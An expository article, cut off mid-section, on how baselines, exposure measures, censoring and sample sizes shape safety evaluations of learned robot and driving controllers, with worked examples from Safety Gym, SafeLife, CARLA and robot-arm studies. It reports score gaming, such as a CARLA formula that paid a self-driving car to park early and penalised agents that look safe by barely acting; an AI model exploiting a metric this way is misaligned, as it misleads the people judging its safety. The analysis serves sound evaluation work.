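# Baselines in safety evaluations of learned control policies

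## Learned controllers, safety measures and the purpose of a baseline

A learned control policy is a program that chooses the actions of a robot, vehicle or other system. Its developers produce it by training instead of writing out every rule. Such programs now do part of the work in self-driving cars, drones and legged robots. Before one of them operates near people, somebody has to judge how safe it is, and a number alone is seldom enough to do that. A failure rate of 4% may be good or bad, depending on how often other controllers fail at the same job. The controller used for comparison is the baseline. Evaluators have many to choose from, and their choice can make the same result look good or bad.

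### Policies, episodes and rewards

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Given the machine's situation as measured by its sensors, the policy determines what the machine does next. A policy can be anything from a small lookup table to a large neural network, and it can give a single action for each state or probabilities for several. Engineers usually call whatever carries out this mapping a controller.

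Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each time step the policy picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The reward does not identify the right action. Sutton and Barto explain in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that if an action brings low reward, the policy may change to pick a different one the next time that situation occurs. The total reward over time matters most, since an action that brings high reward now can lead to low rewards many steps later. Many tasks divide naturally into episodes, each running from the start until success, failure or a time limit. For these tasks, the training algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards per episode.

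An example from the same book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how this works and where it goes wrong for safety. A robot collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each can. If the battery runs flat, a person has to rescue the robot, and the reward for that step is −3. A complete policy can be written in two lines, one for each battery level.

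Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as symbols, so the values here are invented. A search brings in two cans on average, and waiting brings in none. Half of all searches on a high battery leave it low, and one search in ten on a low battery ends in a rescue. With these values, the policy with the highest reward always searches, even when the battery is low. It earns about 1.58 per step in the long run and needs rescuing about once every twelve steps. A cautious policy that recharges whenever the battery is low needs no rescues but earns only 1.33. The cautious policy earns more only if the penalty for a rescue is larger than 6. An office manager who wants at most one rescue in fifty steps would not have guessed that figure, and knowing it would not have helped, because the best policy switches at 6 from about one rescue every twelve steps to none.

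### Cost and constraint

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues against folding safety into the reward. A designer who does this must choose a penalty for unsafe behavior, but cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The policy learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too severe. The paper proposes recording safety separately. Alongside the reward, the environment returns a cost, which in the simplest case is 1 on every step where something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise. The designer then sets a limit on the total cost.

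The mathematical name for this arrangement is a constrained Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is a model in which the odds of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken.) With $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for the cost and $d$ for the limit, the problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

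The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the limit. This is still the usual formulation. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exactly this form, while *SGPC* (2026) gives less weight to later rewards and costs. For the can-collecting robot, the manager can now directly specify the desired limit of at most one rescue per fifty steps. The best policy within that limit searches on about 44% of its low-battery steps and recharges on the rest.

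Ray and colleagues had further reasons for the split. Beyond some point, more safety tends to make no practical difference, and a limit can express this where a penalty cannot. A rule such as "do not strike a person" also carries over from one job to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another. Critics object that constraints only move the difficulty, because someone still has to write the cost function and may leave out a hazard. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments, just as they learn reward functions. That is a reasonable reply about training, but the objection still matters for evaluation. In one task in Safety Gym, the set of simulated tasks released with the proposal, a vase stands in the robot's way and hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a cost of zero does not show that the robot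 left the vase intact.

A policy can also meet the constraint even when unsafe events occur. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a recent set of simulated robot tasks, call a policy safe when its cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. A policy with a cost of 200 in one episode out of ten and zero in the others would average 20 and pass. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that most earlier work allows a positive limit, and sets its own at zero. This is far stricter because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if unsafe events have no chance of happening.

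People choose the safety limit, so a reader who learns that a policy scored 24 against a limit of 25 knows that it passed but not whether passing was hard. To find out, someone has to run other controllers through the same test.

### The families of baseline

Besides its use in comparing controllers, the word "baseline" has two other meanings in this field. In policy gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly in the direction of higher reward, a baseline is a term that the algorithm subtracts from the reward to make its estimates less noisy without shifting them on average, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) explains. In research on side effects, a baseline is a reference state of the world, such as the state that would have resulted if the machine had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise a machine for departing from this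 state in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*.

Some of these comparisons include controllers that nobody would install. A random controller, for example, picks each action at random from those allowed. Evaluators run it to find out whether the task is dangerous. If a robot acting at random gets through the course unharmed, a learned policy's clean record on that course is very weak evidence that the policy is safe.

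Researchers use a do-nothing controller, which takes no action or repeats one neutral action, to test whether acting carries any risk. A parked delivery robot runs into nobody, so any collisions the learned policy causes result from moving. In some systems, however, inaction is itself the hazard. In the L2RPN competition, controllers reroute power through a simulated electricity grid to keep it from collapsing, and the organisers set the scale so that doing nothing scores 0. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports tests in which the grid lasted a median of 229 time steps under a do-nothing controller and 1,014 under a simple hand-written rule.

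That rule is a scripted controller, a category that ranges from a few if-then statements to a carefully tuned feedback law. Comparing a learned policy with a scripted controller tests whether learning beats engineering, and the result is often less favorable to the policy than a comparison with chance. The greedy grid rule simulates each candidate action one step ahead and takes the one with the best immediate result. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that a learned agent that gets close to this rule is usually quite good. In the same tests, the greedy rule averaged 37.9 points and Senior, an earlier learned agent, averaged 37.1, a gap much smaller than the standard deviation of either score. Doing nothing scored zero, so a comparison with that baseline alone would have made Senior look like a great success.

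Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2025), in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*, compared learned policies with three such baselines. Their simulated agent moves among 40 people while a disease spreads, and the episode normally ends when the agent catches it, so longer episodes are better. Policies from three training algorithms all lasted significantly longer than an agent that stood still and one that moved at random, which did equally badly. The third baseline was a scripted agent that at every step moved as far as it could from the nearest infected person. Its episodes were significantly longer than those of all three learned policies, though the averages were close enough for their confidence intervals to overlap. When the simulated people commuted between home and work instead of wandering, a learned policy did better than the script, so even a comparison with a good script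 holds only for the conditions tested.

A prior learned policy is an earlier product of training, most often the version now in service. It serves as a baseline for checking whether an update has made the controller less safe. An average failure rate can hide new failures, because the new version may fail less often overall and still fail in situations where the old one was reliable.

The unconstrained agent is another baseline of this kind. Researchers train it for reward alone, ignoring cost, to see how much danger that creates and how much reward a safer policy gives up. Tomilin and colleagues describe one episode of a task in which a simulated robot travels from goal to goal across a floor with hazard zones. The unconstrained agent went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A policy trained under a cost limit avoided most of them and reached 31, so it gave up only two goals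 in that episode. The constrained policy's score alone would not have shown how small the difference was. The unconstrained agent is still a weak baseline for safety because it was not trained to be safe, and any safe-learning method should at least achieve a lower cost.

The remaining baseline is human performance. When a machine is to take over a job that people do today, the public mostly wants to know whether it will do the job better than they do. This comparison is easy to make in video games. *Guardian* (2025) tests a safety method on Atari games, and its results table includes scores for a random player and a human beside those of the learned agents. The comparison is harder for driving, because someone must first decide which drivers to count, on which streets and in what weather.

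### One failure rate beside four others

In an invented example, a warehouse tests a learned policy for a robot that carries boxes across a busy floor. An episode counts as a failure if the robot hits something. The learned policy fails in 4% of episodes. The evaluators put four other controllers through the same test.

| Baseline | Its failure rate | The learned policy's 4% in comparison |
|---|---|---|
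| Random controller | 60% | a 93% reduction |
| Scripted controller | 3% | a 33% increase |
| Previous policy | 6% | a reduction of one third |
| Do-nothing controller | 0%, with no box delivered | a loss of safety |

Going from 60 failures to 4 is a 93% reduction. Going from 3 to 4 is a 33% increase, and going from 6 to 4 is a 33% reduction. The do-nothing controller never hits anything, so the percentage change from it is undefined, but the collision rate rises from zero to one episode in 25.

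Every figure in the right-hand column is true, but some are more useful than others. The 93% reduction is the most impressive, though it doesn't bear on any decision the warehouse faces, because the random controller was never a candidate. It does show that a robot can collide with things on this floor, so a low failure rate there is informative. If the warehouse already runs the previous policy, the one-third reduction matters most and is a reason to install the update. If it could just as well run the script, the 33% increase matters more, and the learned policy needs some other advantage, such as speed, to justify the extra collisions. The new version may improve on earlier learned policies and still collide more often than a conventionally engineered script.

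The two comparisons that matter most to the warehouse also show the smallest differences, one and two episodes in a hundred. Chance alone could produce differences that small unless the evaluators ran very many episodes. If people with trolleys currently do the carrying, readers can't tell from this table whether the robot is safer than they are, because nobody counted their collisions.

The do-nothing controller has the lowest failure rate of the five, so an evaluator who ranked them by failure rate alone would recommend a controller that does nothing. An evaluation should therefore report the number of completed tasks alongside the failure rate.

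## What task duration and failure rates can and cannot show

The warehouse evaluators counted failures per episode, but they could just as well have counted them per second, per time step or per delivered box. The quantity they divide by is called the exposure. Changing it can reverse which of two controllers has the lower failure rate, even when the rates are calculated from the same test runs.

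### Failures per task and failures per second

A controller's hazard is the rate at which it fails at a given moment, counting only episodes that have not already failed. If the hazard stays at a constant value $h$, the chance of lasting for a time $T$ without failure is $e^{-hT}$, so

$$P(\text{failure within } T) = 1 - e^{-hT}.$$

Two hypothetical controllers carry the same boxes across the same floor. Controller B is half as likely as Controller A to fail in any given second but takes three times as long to finish the job.

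| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per second | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Time per task | 20 s | 60 s |
| Failures per 100 tasks attempted | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Failures per 100 tasks completed | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures per hour of running | 7.2 | 3.6 |

A is safer per task, but B is safer per second. If the warehouse has 1,000 boxes to move each day, A causes about 39 failures and B about 58. If the robot instead works a fixed eight-hour shift among people, B causes half as many failures as A. Most workplaces have a fixed amount of work, so the rate per task is more useful. A rate per second also favors slow policies, and some planners in driving simulations collide less because they drive slowly.

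Failures per completed task differ little from failures per attempt here, because both controllers nearly always finish. The difference is much larger for a controller that often fails to finish. If a robot collides in 2% of its episodes and delivers a box in only 20%, it causes ten collisions for every 100 deliveries. Failure rates per time step can also mislead, because they depend on how often a policy acts. A policy that acts 50 times a second takes five times as many steps as one that acts ten times a second, so with the same hazard per second its failure rate per step is a fifth as high.

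The constant-hazard model also predicts how reliability falls as tasks get longer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies it to AI agents doing software tasks, measuring task length by the time a person would need. Under this model, doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a framework for testing robots on simulated factory work, uses the same arithmetic. A robot that completes 95% of single jobs gets through 20 in a row only 36% of the time, while one that completes 99% does so 82% of the time. This calculation assumes the jobs are independent, but on a real production line a part dropped in one job may block the next.

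It is hard to find out whether hazards are constant, because the average hazard in a test can fall even when the hazard of each task stays the same. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a hazard of 0.01 per second, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.001. The average hazard at the start is 0.0055. After 300 seconds, only 5% of the hard tasks are still running, against 74% of the easy ones, so the average among the remaining tasks has dropped to about 0.0016. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis and now thinks that agents' hazards decline during a task. Zhao then proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show whether this is so, since they are compatible even with a hazard that rises within every task.

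Zhao also found in four experiments with language models that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps the short and long versions shared. So a model can do worse on the first part of a long task than on the same steps alone. Nobody has shown that robots behave this way, but an evaluator who wants to know how a robot performs over an hour should test it for an hour rather than extrapolate from one minute.

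### Short episodes, long episodes and SafeLife

A robot's episode may be short because it succeeded quickly or crashed early, and long because it survived or froze. In the previous section's epidemic simulation and power grid, longer episodes were better because an episode normally ended when something went wrong, but for a delivery robot shorter episodes are usually better.

Failed runs can be short or long. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a robot arm that places a cube in a tray. Most of its failed attempts ended early, when the gripper let go over the tray and the cube landed beside it, and a few ran until the time limit. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a large study of robot arms by the Toyota Research Institute, tested a policy that had to turn a cup upside down in simulation. In 89 of 200 runs, the robot never left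 its starting position. Those runs lasted as long as the test allowed, but a robot that doesn't move is unlikely to break anything.

Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on the definition. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines failure as not completing the task. By that definition, a robot that never moves fails, while one that knocks over a glass on its way to a cup succeeds if it still completes the task. *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control many robot arms, lets the agents retry failed steps, so a task can end correctly after many failures. It therefore reports task completion separately from the share of steps that failed at least once. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends also listing each type of failure with its frequency. In its example, six policies learned to handle a bowl from the same data, and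 one missed the bowl nine times while three never missed it.

The SafeLife benchmark measures task performance, time and damage separately. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built it on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbors are alive. An agent moves around the grid, earns reward for creating patterns in marked squares or removing red ones, then heads for an exit. The benchmark tests whether the agent also destroys fragile green patterns nearby, which have no effect on its reward. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later used SafeLife to test a method for preventing such damage, because each level offers many chances to do harm, while earlier test worlds offered only one.

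SafeLife scores performance as the share of the task completed, episode length as the number of steps, capped at about 1,000, and side effects as the disturbance to the green patterns. Some patterns change on their own, so the benchmark compares the outcome with that of a copy of the level in which the agent does nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley trained some agents on reward alone and others with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

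| Task | Penalty | Performance | Length | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, static level | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| Create patterns, static level | 1.5 | 0.26 | 980 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns, level with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 |
| Remove patterns, level with random growth | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64% got there | 473 | 0.62 |
| Find the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% got there | 968 | 0.65 |

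Judged by side effects alone, the penalised agent in the removal task is almost perfectly safe, but it completed only 1% of its task and reached the step cap every time. The penalised agent in the exit task also reached the cap nearly every time, but it did slightly more damage than the agent without a penalty. Episodes near the cap therefore involved almost no harm in one task and a great deal in another.

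A single combined score would hide this. Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, a write-up by a company that makes software for tracking training runs, uses

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects}).$$

An agent that never acts scores about zero. With Wainwright and Eckersley's averages, the formula gives the unpenalised removal agent about 23 and the unpenalised creation agent about −21, which is worse than doing nothing. Halving the weight on side effects raises the creation agent's score to about 14, so whether it ranks above or below the agent that never acts depends on the chosen weight.

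### Time limits and competing endings

When a run reaches its time limit, the evaluators know only that the event they were waiting for would have taken longer. Statisticians call such a run censored. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) points out that treating the limit as the true duration systematically underestimates survival times. It also makes the average depend on the chosen limit. *OSCAR* (2026), a study of robots that must wait for obstacles to clear or find a way around them, records every unsuccessful run as 3,600 seconds, the timeout, and attributes one baseline's poor average to this large value. A limit of 7,200 seconds would have made that average even worse.

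Leaving out unfinished runs is no better, because it can favor a policy that finishes only the easy jobs, as *HolidayFactory 1.0* notes. The time limit also affects success rates. In the Toyota study, robots unexpectedly turned a mug right side up more often in the real world than in simulation. The simulator cut runs off at a fixed time, while a human operator decided when to end the real ones. Cutting the real runs off at the simulator's limit lowered their success rate to a level similar to the simulation's. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks, avoids depending on one limit by reporting the success rate at every deadline on a grid.

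The standard way to use censored runs is a survival curve, which gives the share of runs still free of failure at each time. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it step by step. Say ten robots start work and one collides at 10 seconds, so 9/10 survive. At 15 seconds an operator stops four of the others to change their batteries. One of the remaining five collides at 20 seconds, so 4/5 of those still under observation survive. The estimate at 20 seconds is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Counting two collisions in ten runs would give 0.80, because it treats the four stopped robots as if they had survived to 20 seconds. The method assumes that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to its risk of failure. If an operator stops robots that look about to crash, the assumption fails and the curve is too high.

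Completion needs different treatment because completion and failure are competing endings, and whichever comes first rules out the other. A robot that has delivered its box can no longer collide on that delivery. If a robot collides at a rate of 0.002 per second and completes its task at a rate of 0.05 per second, about 3.7% of its runs end in a collision within a minute. An analyst who treats completed runs as censored gets 11.3%, which is the risk over a full minute of continuous work rather than the risk during a delivery. If the robot completed tasks twice as fast with the same collision rate, the share of runs that eventually end in a collision would fall from 3.8% to 2.0%, although the robot would be no safer in any given second.

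*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) applies survival analysis to four learned policies on a real robot arm that moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. The main result for each policy is a curve showing the share of items placed by a given time. The paper treats timeouts as censored, but it counts unrecoverable failures, such as an item lost outside the bins, as placements that never happen. Censoring these failures would have assumed that the items might still be placed.

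The ranking of the four policies depends on which measure is taken from the curves. GR00T has the highest success rate within 30 seconds. OpenPI is the fastest relative to a human operator, averaged over the four kinds of object. ACT is the most likely to beat the human in a single attempt because it has more very quick successes, though it falls behind later. None of these measures harm. ACT had the fewest safety stops, about three (2.0% of episodes) against about seven (4.2%) for each of the other two, but these counts are far too small to show that it is safer.

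### Stopping early and counting less

Many tests end an episode at the first failure, so each episode records at most one. Suppose two policies collide 0.05 and 0.1 times per second on a 60-second task. If episodes continue after a collision, the policies average three and six collisions per episode. If episodes end at the first collision, the averages are 0.95 and just under 1.00, so the second policy looks only 5% worse even though it collides twice as often. Dividing these averages by the average episode lengths, 19 and 10 seconds, recovers the rates of 0.05 and 0.1 per second.

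A policy can also gain by stopping before its failures pile up. Leaderboard 2.0 of the driving simulator CARLA ranked self-driving programs by the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrank with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this formula pays a car to park. Let $L$ be the length of the route in kilometers and $I$ the factor by which infractions shrink the score per kilometer. A car that stops after a fraction $x$ of the route can expect a score of

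$$100\,x\,I^{xL}.$$

The first part grows in proportion to the distance while the second shrinks exponentially, so the score peaks at $-1/\ln I$ kilometers. With the team's estimate of $I = 0.43$, that is about 1.2 km, on routes more than ten kilometers long. When they stopped their car after 1.5 km, the completed share of the route fell from 69% to 11%, but the driving score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 even though the car drove no better. They propose basing the penalty on infractions per kilometer, so that driving farther always raises the score. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), Leaderboard 2.1 has since revised its penalty to reward finishing the route.

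### The case for cost rate

Ray and colleagues also chose a rate for Safety Gym. Their cost rate, $\rho_c$, is the total cost over the whole of training divided by the total number of steps. It includes the accidents a policy causes while it is still learning, which a test of the finished policy leaves out. They expected the choice to be controversial and defended it. A lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and people can compare rates, but not totals, between training runs of different lengths. The rate also counts every unsafe event, whereas some other measures count only the cost above the limit. Ray and colleagues object to those measures because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether they fall above or below the limit.

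The rate has a simple connection to the constraint. If $T_{\text{ep}}$ is the mean length of an episode and $d$ the cost limit, the average episode during training met the limit when

$$\rho_c\,T_{\text{ep}} \le d.$$

For episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25, the cost rate may be at most 0.025.

Ray and colleagues admit two weaknesses in the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. A training run whose cost swings between extremes can have the same rate as a steady one, though nobody would prefer the erratic run. A much longer run can also make a bad start look less serious. A policy that causes 1,000 unsafe events while learning and none afterwards has a cost rate of 0.01 after 100,000 steps and 0.001 after a million, although the harm is the same. Evaluators should therefore publish the total cost alongside the rate.

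The inequality can also miss an unsafe policy when a crash ends the episode. A policy that always crashes on its tenth step, at a cost of 1, has a high cost rate of 0.1, but over ten steps that comes to a total of only 1, well within a limit of 25. As the CRAX limit showed, an average can also hide episodes with very high costs, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that experimenters can only estimate the expected cost from a finite number of runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) applies the same concern to single steps, since many safe steps can hide one with a very high cost. It adds up the violations at each step and doesn't let steps well inside the limit offset them.

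### Putting the baseline into the score

The simplest way to compare a policy with its baseline is to subtract one failure rate from the other. With a very weak baseline, this makes quite different policies look alike. The warehouse's random controller failed in 60% of episodes, the previous policy in 6% and the learned policy in 4%, so the two policies improve on the random controller by 54 and 56 percentage points. If the baseline is nearly perfect and fails only once in 1,000 episodes, even a policy that never fails improves on it by just 0.1 percentage points.

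Ratios are better for comparing small failure rates, but they can mislead when failures are few or the baseline is weak. Two failures in 1,000 against one in 1,000 gives a ratio of two, which sounds alarming but rests on only three failures. A weak baseline makes any policy look good, and even the warehouse's previous policy has 90% fewer failures than the random controller.

Another common method places the policy on a scale between a random controller and some respected reference, such as a human or a good script:

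$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{policy}-\text{random}}{\text{reference}-\text{random}}.$$

A score of 0% means no better than random, and 100% means as good as the reference. If the reference is the warehouse's script, which fails in 3% of episodes, the learned policy scores (4 − 60)/(3 − 60), or 98%. The previous policy scores 95%, although it fails twice as often as the script. If the reference fails in only 0.1% of episodes, the learned policy still scores 93%, although it fails forty times as often. The random controller fails so often that every competent controller scores within a few points of 100%.

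The scale also becomes unreliable when the random and reference controllers have similar failure rates. Suppose the random controller fails in 5% of episodes, the reference in 4.5% and the policy in 4%. The policy scores 200%. If the reference's measured rate happens to be 4.9% by chance, the policy scores 1,000%.

One of Safety Gym's normalised scores has this problem. Ray and colleagues take the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the limit and divide it by an unconstrained agent's excess. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 30 scores 0.1 if the unconstrained agent has a cost of 75, and 10 if it has a cost of 25.5. They keep the divisor at one millionth or more to prevent division by zero, so if the unconstrained agent meets the limit, the same policy scores five million, and that one task would dominate the average across tasks. The score makes sense only on tasks where the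 unconstrained agent exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

Even a well-behaved baseline can change the order of two policies. In Arkhangelskiy's robot trials, GR00T averaged 77.2 seconds per item and OpenPI 77.7, with a cap of 240 seconds. But OpenPI scores higher, at 13.8% of human speed against GR00T's 13.3%, if one divides the human's time by the policy's for each kind of object and averages the results. Both gaps are well within the range of chance.

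### How many runs a comparison needs

A controller that completes 40 runs without a failure may still have a true failure rate of about 7%. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 40 clean runs is $(1-p)^{40}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 7.2%. With 95% confidence, then, 40 clean runs rule out only rates above 7.2%. Controller A, which fails in 3.9% of its tasks, would complete 40 runs without a failure about one time in five. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs.

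Small tests leave far more room. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95% intervals for every possible result of ten trials, calculated by a standard method named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. An event that never occurred in ten trials could still have a true rate of 28%. (Wilson's interval also allows for error on the other side, so for 40 clean runs its upper end is nearly 9% instead of 7%.)

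*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, estimates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after 10 runs and 10 points after 100. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 runs to report a single rate. But Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on learned robot policies and found that 10 to 20 runs per condition was typical and that none of the papers gave confidence intervals. Even 100 runs are too few when failures are rare. Four failures in 100 runs, for example, are compatible with a true failure rate from 1.6% to 9.8%.

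Comparisons need more runs still. A usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, at a 5% significance level. With true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $\bar p$, the number of runs for each controller is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 runs per policy as the number needed to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one, which agrees with this formula. By the same formula, distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 2% one takes about 1,140 runs per controller. Distinguishing the warehouse's learned policy, at 4%, from its script, at 3%, would take about 5,300 runs of each.

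The uncertainty in a policy's improvement over its baseline includes the baseline's own error, which evaluators often forget when they copy a baseline's figure from an earlier publication. If a policy fails in 8 of 200 runs and its baseline in 12 of 200, the improvement is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. An evaluator who treats the baseline's 6% failure rate as exact will report a margin of 2.7 points.

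A copied figure also comes from different test conditions, which can affect the results more than the choice of policy does. In Arkhangelskiy's trials, moving the camera and the bin from the same side to opposite sides shifted one policy's completion rate by 22 points. The Toyota study guarded against this by running every policy from the same starting arrangement before moving on to the next arrangement. The operator matched the scene to an image overlaid on the camera view. The policies ran in random order, and the operator did not know which one was running. Pairing can greatly reduce the number of runs needed when both policies fail from the same difficult starts. If a policy with a 2% failure rate fails only where one with a 4% rate also fails, the comparison needs roughly a third as many runs as it would without pairing. If their failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number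 of runs, but it still prevents one policy from getting the easier starts.

All of this assumes that runs are independent. When factory jobs follow one another without a reset, each starts in the conditions left by earlier jobs, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* treats the whole run as one observation, however many jobs it contains. The intervals in the Toyota study describe particular trained policies. Because training is also random, retraining with a different seed might produce a better or worse policy.

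Some methods need fewer runs. Sequential tests stop as soon as the evidence is clear, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports needing up to 70% fewer runs when they are combined with graded measures of progress. Arkhangelskiy separated two pairs of closely matched policies with 25 to 30 runs per object by comparing entire curves of completion times, where a comparison of success rates might need 600 to 1,500 paired runs. But completion times measure speed, so they can show that two policies behave differently long before anyone knows which injures people less often.

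### "No significant difference" and equal safety

If a test finds no significant difference, the controllers may be equally safe, or the test may have been too small to detect a difference. *Practice Is Not Free* compared two conditions of robot practice, with three sessions of one and two of the other. Every session in the first condition had a higher success rate than every session in the second. Even this result, the most lopsided possible, had a p-value of 0.1, because five sessions can be divided into groups of three and two in only ten ways. No comparison of so few sessions could have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

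Overlapping confidence intervals mislead in a similar way. The Toyota researchers warn that two intervals can overlap even when a proper test finds a difference between the policies. This happens because independent errors partly cancel. If each rate has a margin of error of 3 points, the margin on their difference is about 4.2 points, not 6.

To claim that a new controller is as safe as an old one, evaluators need a non-inferiority test. Before the test, they set a margin, which is the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept. They then calculate a confidence interval for the increase and make the claim only if the whole interval lies below the margin. Suppose two controllers each fail in 2 of 50 runs. The measured difference is zero, but the 95% interval runs from about 8 points better to 8 points worse, so the result is very weak evidence of equal safety. With a margin of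 1 point and true failure rates of 4% for both, the evaluators would need about 6,000 runs of each controller for an 80% chance of passing the test. Statistics cannot determine the margin, so someone has to justify it to the people who work beside the robot. At a baseline rate of 4%, a margin of 1 point means accepting up to a quarter more failures.

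## Simulated benchmarks that compare safe learners with ordinary learners

Most comparisons between safe learners and ordinary ones happen in simulation, where collisions injure no one and a computer can run thousands of episodes. The usual baseline is an unconstrained agent, trained for reward alone. Researchers use it to show that a task is dangerous, and they report other agents' scores relative to its own. Some benchmarks also use it to set the safety limit. All three uses depend on how well the unconstrained agent was trained.

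### Dividing by an unconstrained agent

Safety Gym, released in 2019, set the pattern for these benchmarks. Its 18 environments combine three simulated robots (a simple one called Point, a wheeled Car and a four-legged Doggo) with three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Ray and colleagues trained two ordinary algorithms there, PPO and TRPO, both of which improve a policy in small steps to keep training stable. They wanted to show that an agent does not stay safe merely by being good at its task. The unconstrained agents earned high rewards, but their safety costs rose well above the limit of 25 per episode.

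The safe algorithms were PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO (constrained policy optimization). The Lagrangian methods multiply the cost by a penalty weight, λ, and subtract the result from the reward. During training, λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while the cost is below it. CPO instead recalculates the weight from scratch at every update.

Rewards differ greatly between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each score by unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment before averaging. In their results, return is the total reward per episode, violation is the cost above the limit, and the cost rate is measured over all of training.

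| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of PPO's excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks above CPO despite earning less than a third of CPO's return. This result surprised them because CPO's inventors had found the opposite, apparently on easier tasks.

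The table also lets readers calculate cost per unit of reward, which Ray and colleagues do not do. PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate is 0.245 times PPO's and its return is 0.24 times PPO's, so the ratio of its cost per unit of reward to PPO's is 1.02. By this measure, the agent is safer because it does less. If it kept working until it had earned as much reward as PPO, it would cause about as many unsafe events. For CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, the ratio is about 0.8.

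These ratios should be read with caution because they divide one average over 18 different environments by another, and they compare the cost of the whole training run with the return of the finished policy. PPO-Lagrangian's overall ratio of 1.02 also combines modest successes on two robots with a failure on a third. Its ratio is 0.80 on Point and 0.64 on Car, so with those robots it earned more reward per unsafe event than PPO did. On Doggo, a four-legged robot that only ordinary training taught to walk, its return was 0.0 and its cost rate was 0.218, about a fifth of PPO's.

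### Reference agents that learned the task badly

An unconstrained agent may do anything that a constrained agent may do. With $J_r$ for expected reward, $J_c$ for expected cost and $d$ for the limit,

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi:\,J_c(\pi)\le d} J_r(\pi).$$

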